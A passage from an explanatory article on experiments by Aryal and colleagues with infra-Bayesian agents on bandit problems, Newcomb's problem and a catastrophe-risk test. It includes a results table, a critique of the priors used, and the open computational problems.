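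In the second, an unknown mechanism reset the chances of reward at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always took the second arm, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of reward. At worst it loses 0.3 per step compared with the better arm, while an agent that always takes the first arm can lose 0.5. Each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one extreme combination of chances. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a uniform prior would also have favoured the second arm, so the result shows the danger of a bad prior more than an advantage over Bayesian methods.

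The third test was Newcomb's problem with \$1 in the transparent box, \$10 or nothing in the opaque one, and a predictor that is right with probability $\alpha$. Taking one box earns $10\alpha$ on average and taking both earns $11-10\alpha$, so taking one box is better when $\alpha$ is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly on both sides of this threshold. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. It computed each policy's value from a model that already contained the link between policy and prediction, so any program that compares whole policies in such a model would find the same answer.

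In the fourth test, the agent had to learn which of two arms gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and which did so with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the 0.7 arm had a small chance of a catastrophic loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had a prior over the two arms but none over whether the world was risky. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that did have one. Some were greedy, always taking the arm with the higher expected reward. Others used Thompson sampling, which draws a model at random from the agent's current beliefs and acts on it.

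| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | – | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
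| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | – | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 0.01 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The regrets are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, in which case each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to the regret on average. On those figures, in the mostly risky setting, the median infra-Bayesian run would include one pull of the trapped arm, and the median run of the greedy agent with the wrong prior would include about 63. In the mostly safe setting, the infra-Bayesian agent took the worse arm about 99 times in 100, and its median regret was roughly a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian.

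The large gap in risky worlds depends on how wrong the prior was. Once a greedy Bayesian agent knows which arm gives a reward more often, it expects $0.7-10\alpha$ from that arm and 0.3 from the other, where $\alpha$ is its current probability for a risky world. It therefore avoids the trap whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.04. An agent with a prior of 10 per cent would have been about as cautious as the infra-Bayesian one, but the experiment had no such baseline.

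These problems are small enough that one can work out the right answers by hand and check that the program finds them. They don't show how often a realistic prior would be this far off. None of the tests compared the infra-Bayesian update with prior-by-prior updating, so they provide no evidence on whether storing the value of excluded branches helps an agent in practice.

### What remains hard to compute

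Aryal and colleagues kept their sets small enough to list every corner. Combining hypotheses makes the list grow quickly, because a weighted mixture of several sets can have a corner for each way of choosing one corner from every set. Ten hypotheses with two corners each can produce 1,024 corners.

Representing a predictor requires an even larger state space, since the hidden state has to include the predicted policy. With two actions and two possible observations, there are 128 deterministic policies for three steps and more than two billion for five. Planning in general supra-POMDPs is also computationally hard because the state is hidden. Even for supra-MDPs, where the state is visible, no known efficient algorithm achieves square-root regret.

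The open problems Aryal and colleagues list include continuous states, large classes of hypotheses and function approximation, which replaces tables of values with a fitted formula such as a neural network. Their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of steps. They name decisions over several steps as the next goal, and this is the first setting in which an agent could meet a reversal like the one in the urn.
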